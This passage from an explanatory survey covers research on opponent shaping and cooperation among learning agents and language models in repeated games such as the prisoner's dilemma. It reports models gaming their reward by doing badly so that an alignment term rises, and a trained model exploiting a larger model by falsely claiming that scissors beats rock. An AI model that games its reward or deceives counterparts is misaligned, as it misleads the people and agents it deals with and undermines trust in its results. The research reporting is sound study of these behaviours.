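The winning strategy also looks less like reciprocity than you would expect from its score. With β = 1, the players guarded their own bushes and zapped anyone who came close. With β = 0.5, most runs ended in greedy picking. With β = 2, the players moved around the bushes and left some apples on each. This strategy gave the group the highest payoff, but greedy players could exploit it, and it did badly in the tests.

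### Training language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applies the method to language models, which have already learned many human ideas about fairness. Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and four coauthors first tested whether these ideas keep the models from both ending up worse off, as simpler selfish learners do.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each copy maximized its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B, every model cooperated some of the time at first and then drifted toward defection.

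A second game, Split, resembles the negotiation game above. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players send each other one message and then say how many coins they want. Each player averages about 50 a round if the one with the winning hand always gets all the coins, but only 27.5 if both always ask for everything. After selfish training, the models told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

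The researchers then used Advantage Alignment to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, eight times for each game. In the table below, the greedy and cooperative opponents in Split follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy opponents are models trained on their own payoff, and the cooperative opponents are models trained on the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Pairing | Split | Trust-and-Split |
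|---|---|---|
| Two aligned models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Aligned / cooperative | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Aligned / greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Cooperative / greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

An aligned model loses little to a greedy one, while a cooperative model loses a lot. The aligned models also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, as expected of learners that still pursue their own payoff.

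In both Split and Trust-and-Split, the aligned model's average includes two failures, out of eight runs, that ended in greedy play. The other six runs must therefore have averaged about 119 in Split and 46 in Trust-and-Split.

Without the alignment term, every run ended in greedy play. Adding practice against older copies of the model prevented a collapse in Split. In Trust-and-Split, the model learned almost nothing unless the researchers compared games with the same hands, which separates skill from luck.

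A harder test is to train an opponent specifically to exploit the finished model. The researchers first tried this on GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, which they held fixed and ran with little reasoning. A selfishly trained 7-billion-parameter model began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, partly by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, accepted the same claim in a single run. Both are 2025 models on a low reasoning setting, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

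Against a fixed aligned model, the selfish learner couldn't find such an opening, and it learned to cooperate. Q1 also learned to cooperate against Godfather in 2001, but here the aligned model had learned its strategy, and the game included conversation and private information.

Simply telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the other two games.

### What the learner must know

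During training, the learner needs the opponent's payoffs to estimate the opponent's advantages. This is easy when the opponent is a copy of the learner, as it was in most of this training. Duque and colleagues made the item values public in their negotiation game because the method would otherwise have had an unfair edge over the selfish learners. After training, the learner no longer needs the opponent's payoffs and acts only on what it observes.

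A company could therefore train a program against copies of itself and then deploy it against unfamiliar opponents. But the program would have learned to influence opponents that share its payoffs and choose actions based on estimated value in the way LOQA assumes. Aghajohari and colleagues name the second assumption as LOQA's main limitation, since an opponent that doesn't act on such estimates may not respond to the program's attempts to influence it.

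The strength β must also be chosen carefully, because the learner becomes greedy if it is too low. When β was too high, the language models exploited the alignment term. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so a model could increase the term by doing badly while its opponent also did badly. With the same settings, all three training runs of Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, broke down and produced malformed text.

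### The failed reproductions

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of their tournament test of DUOS because they couldn't reproduce the published results in the prisoner's dilemma. They had written down what would count as success before running the checks.

The test for LOQA required at least two of three runs to match the published strategy. One of three runs matched it with the settings in the paper, and none of three did with the settings in the released code.

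Advantage Alignment had no released code for its prisoner's dilemma experiment. Lee and colleagues first adapted the code for the other games, but that didn't work. They then rebuilt the method on LOQA's code, using the settings from the Advantage Alignment paper. The paper doesn't list its payoffs, so they made three attempts with the payoffs from the LOLA experiments and three with 1.5 added to each payoff, and all six failed.

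The rebuilt version may differ from the original in an important way, and three runs are few for methods whose results vary so much. Lee and colleagues didn't check the Coin Game, the negotiation game or Commons Harvest. Still, the failures fit what the developers reported: a LOQA strategy that deteriorated with further training, a negotiation experiment that relied on results from the best point in each run, and language models that came to act greedily in a quarter of runs.

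The language-model study is the best evidence that the method works in the prisoner's dilemma. Three of its authors also developed Advantage Alignment, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Its models started with some tendency to cooperate, whereas the small networks that Lee and colleagues trained had to discover cooperation from scratch. The study's code is public, so other groups can check its result more easily than the original result.

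## Sequence models and language models that adapt during play

A language model can change how it plays without further training. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a game, but its input includes the record of play, so it may choose different moves as the record grows. Researchers call this in-context learning. LOLA and M-FOS influence an opponent that changes its strategy between matches, whereas a player can influence an in-context learner within a single match.

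Suppose a model has played 20 rounds of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating in ten and defecting in ten. Its opponent cooperated after nine of the ten cooperations and after two of the ten defections. The gap between the two rates, x − y, is about 0.7, which is above 1/2, so the model does best to cooperate if there is little discounting. If the opponent had cooperated after six cooperations and five defections, the gap would be 0.1 and the model would do best to defect. The model can respond in both ways without changing its weights if training has made it sensitive to such differences.

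### Opponents without labels

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues tested whether this kind of adaptation can lead selfish learners to cooperate. They used the same donation game, with 100 rounds per match. Each player is a small recurrent network that summarizes the match so far in 128 numbers, which it updates every round.

Each learner plays half its matches against another learner and half against a memory-one strategy with five random cooperation probabilities. It isn't told which kind it faces, so it has to infer this from play.

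The researchers trained the networks in two ways. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard form of selfish reinforcement learning. The network estimates its future payoff and becomes more likely to repeat moves that turn out better than estimated.

The second method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is the team's own. The network learns to predict the whole record of a match, including its own moves, the opponent's moves and the payoffs. Before each move, the player uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the total payoff Q that would follow from each choice. It then picks a move with probability proportional to

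(predicted probability of that move) × exp(0.01 × Q).

If the network predicts that it will cooperate half the time, and the simulations put cooperation 10 points ahead, the player cooperates with probability 0.525. The researchers then retrain the network on these matches and all earlier ones, so its predictions move slightly toward the better choice. They repeat this cycle 30 times. Before the first cycle, the network trains on 200,000 matches between random memory-one strategies.

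With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the random strategies, or kept them but revealed the opponent's identity at the start of each match. To reveal it, the researchers gave the learner either the memory-one strategy's probabilities or a marker showing that the opponent was another learner.

The second test shows that varied opponents aren't enough on their own, since the opponents were just as varied as before. A learner that knows it is facing another learner can treat those matches separately, without having to work out its opponent's strategy during play. The pair is then in the same position as two selfish learners who meet only each other. Without that knowledge, the learner has to adapt to everyone in the same way, which gives other learners a way to influence it.

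The random strategies also don't teach cooperation by rewarding it. Only one in eight purely reactive strategies would give a selfish learner a reason to cooperate in this game. Partway through training, the learners mostly defected once play had shown that their opponent was a memory-one strategy unlike tit-for-tat, but they cooperated more and more with other learners as a match went on.

### From best response to extortion to cooperation

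Weis and colleagues also trained PPI networks in stages to see how the cooperation comes about.

1. They trained a network only against random memory-one strategies. When they tested it against particular fixed strategies, it found the best response within a single match.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gain. The frozen network's weights never changed, so the new one could influence it only through the record of play.
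3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within a match, each drew the other toward more cooperation, and the weight updates then reinforced that behavior.

Meulemans and colleagues had described the same path from mutual extortion to cooperation, but with selfish learners and shapers as separate kinds of player. Here each network is both, because it adapts selfishly during a match, and over many matches its weights come to favor behavior that shapes how the opponent adapts.

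A2C gave less consistent results. Its extortioner earned about 1.25 a round, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI version, but played irregularly. Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated way to attack the particular network it trained against. Two A2C extortioners first moved toward cooperation, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. A2C learners reached cooperation when half of their opponents were random strategies, so continued practice against such strategies may also help stabilize cooperation.

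### Is ordinary training with varied opponents enough?

Weis and colleagues conclude that training against varied opponents is enough to produce cooperation, and that the approach could scale to large models, which already learn in context. Their experiments show that no player needs a formula for how its opponent learns or a special role as the shaper, but the broader claim needs more support.

Cooperation seems to require hidden identities, but a program that negotiates for a company will often know whom it is dealing with. It might also recognize a copy of itself from how the copy plays. The test with labels suggests that either kind of knowledge could bring back defection.

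The training was also less ordinary than it sounds, because the random strategies covered every kind of memory-one opponent and the researchers tuned A2C's settings separately for each experiment. PPI first practiced on matches between such strategies. When the researchers removed the random strategies from PPI's training, they also removed them from this initial practice, so we can't tell from this test which removal mattered.

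Another problem is that every match lasts exactly 100 rounds, so players that kept count could stop cooperating. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable model might not behave that way.

The evidence so far comes from one game with one set of payoffs. The extortion test used the first-stage network, so it doesn't show whether the finished cooperators could resist an opponent trained to exploit them. Several members of the team also worked on the original account of mutual extortion, and Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the cooperation between neural networks reported there. An independent repetition of the new experiment would therefore be especially useful.

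### A language model that shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* extends opponent shaping from small networks to a language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Marta Emili Garcia Segura and two colleagues at University College London trained one copy as a shaper and another as a selfish learner. Each round, the models answer with a single letter, such as C or D. They can't talk to each other or write out their reasoning before answering.

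The ShapeLLM method divides training into trials of five episodes, each with 20 rounds. The selfish learner sees the outcome of the previous round and updates its weights after every episode. Like M-FOS, the shaper tries to raise its total payoff over many of the opponent's updates, which here means over all 100 rounds of a trial. It updates its own weights only when the trial ends.

The shaper has no access to the opponent's weights. Its prompt gives the outcome of the previous round and running counts of all earlier outcomes in the trial, for example one CC, one CD, two DC and three DD. The counts carry over from one episode to the next, so they reflect how the opponent's behavior has changed, although they leave out the order of events. The shaper can also tell how far the trial has progressed, because the counts add up to the number of rounds played.

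After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives the average payoffs per round.

| Game (T, R, P, S) | Two selfish learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (win 1 or lose 1) | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken (3, 2, −5, 1) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt (3, 4, 1, 0) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
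| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs imply that the opponent cooperated in nearly every round and the shaper in about 3% of rounds. This outcome is worse for the opponent than Press and Dyson's extortion, with which a fixed extortioner could earn at most about 3.67 in this game.

The selfish learner could have earned ten times as much by always defecting, but it didn't learn to. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly. By then the learner probably tried defection too rarely to discover that it earned more. A learner that kept exploring would probably be harder to exploit. Too little exploration was also a problem when the researchers listed the moves in a different order in the prompt.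 Both models then began by cooperating almost every time, and some runs stayed that way until the researchers added an incentive to vary the moves.

The opponent in matching pennies was also weak. It lost more than 99% of rounds, although it could have broken even by tossing a coin. The researchers had given selfish learners a tenth of the usual learning rate in this game, because at the usual rate they settled on predictable moves instead of the random equilibrium.

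When two selfish learners played chicken, one always ended up giving way, but which one varied from run to run. The shaper consistently got its opponent to give way. The Bully strategy achieved the same result in 2001 by defecting every time, so chicken is the weakest evidence that the shaper learned anything sophisticated.

The shaper could exploit opponents even if they didn't start out cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time all ended up earning less than 0.1. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper still earned 3.50 and its opponent 0.53. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each game and type of opponent, often with different settings, so they didn't show that one shaper could handle an unfamiliar opponent.

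They also tested whether the extra information alone could explain the results. They gave the outcome counts to one of two selfish learners but reset the counts after each episode, and the pair still defected in the prisoner's dilemma. This rules out the counts within an episode as the cause. The shaper also remembers earlier episodes and learns from its payoff over the whole trial, and the test can't separate the effects of these two differences.

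### When both players gain

Shaping raised both players' payoffs in the stag hunt without changing the shaper's goal. Nine in ten pairs of selfish learners settled on mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1, although mutual cooperation gives each 4. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for the shaper too, so leading the opponent to it served the shaper's goal, and every pair with a shaper reached it.

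In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to raise the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. They left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The opponent then earned 2.86, nearly three times what it would have earned with another selfish learner. The shaper earned 5.88 with the bonus, which is about 3 if the same play is scored with the original payoffs.

The researchers had considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs. That would have made cooperation the shaper's best move even against a defector. McAvoy and colleagues' learner had the same problem when it pursued only joint payoff. A bonus for mutual cooperation avoids this because the shaper receives it only if the opponent also cooperates.

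### How untrained language models play

Most language models that negotiate or trade for people have had no such training, so it matters how they already respond to an opponent. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, an early study of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that the models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but less well in games that require coordination.

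Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. How a model responds to its opponent is more informative than its overall rate, because it determines whether cooperating with the model benefits a partner. The last two columns below use Affonso's response rates to estimate a partner's earnings per round in a long game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

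| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |

The first three models would give a selfish learner a strong reason to cooperate, though nobody trained them to shape opponents. The learner would also do better against them by cooperating than by alternating between cooperation and defection. A selfish learner would learn to defect against the last two, and LLaMA even cooperated more often with opponents that had just defected than with those that had just cooperated.

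These estimates treat each model as if it reacted only to the opponent's last move. Affonso also pooled the rates across several games and all opponents, including some that always defect. Many of the responses to defection therefore probably occurred during long runs of defection, so the models may forgive a single defection more often than the table suggests.

The games had a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10 to 20%. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 14. Gemini's timing fits the best response. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round, so against tit-for-tat it would earn less than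 half of the 32 points.

Some language models take a fixed ending into account, which is a reason to doubt that Weis and colleagues' result will carry over to larger models. Others don't find even a simple best response during play.

The comparison between models isn't entirely even, because Affonso tested most of the frontier models only against fixed strategies, with one game for each pairing, while the smaller models also played each other. From older to newer models, cooperation fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. These shifts make it hard to guess how the newest models of late 2026, which the studies here don't cover, would play.

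Instructions also matter. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximize their own points. In single-round games, the newer models nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from mutual defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation, average payoffs rose from 7% to 59% when the same partners met repeatedly. The models usually explained their choices in terms of self-interest, so the cooperation didn't depend on goodwill.

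In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90% and found little effect on the models' play. That needn't be a mistake, because reciprocal cooperation can be stable in this version of the game whenever the chance exceeds 50%. However, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models' cooperation hardly responded to either the chance of continuing or the reward for cooperating, whereas people usually respond to both.

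Some models also fail to adjust when their partners keep changing. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated every time in both conditions, and a Gemma model dropped only from 93% to 88%. In contrast, the models in *CoopEval* cooperated much less when partners changed, even though they could see each new partner's past moves. The instruction to maximize points may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models.

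A model can instead write a complete strategy before the game starts, so that it adapts during play only in ways the strategy allows. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative strategies were not easily exploited. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies without revising them, an aggressive and a cooperative strategy each earned about 1.1 points a round against each other, while two cooperative strategies each earned 3.

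Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 players in which successful types spread. When each type started with equal numbers, aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. This rose to between 14% and 40% when one move in ten went wrong. With the same error rate and eight aggressive players at the start, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance. Errors therefore removed most of the advantage of cooperation, as they do for two tit-for-tat players.

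None of these experiments tests whether an untrained model can resist a shaper. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), in which models played as seeker or hider against a program that models how its opponent learns. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version did worse, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. More reasoning effort did not consistently help. These results don't suggest that larger models are automatically harder to outmaneuver, though the comparisons mix different prompts and budgets, and Qwen2.5 is an old model family.
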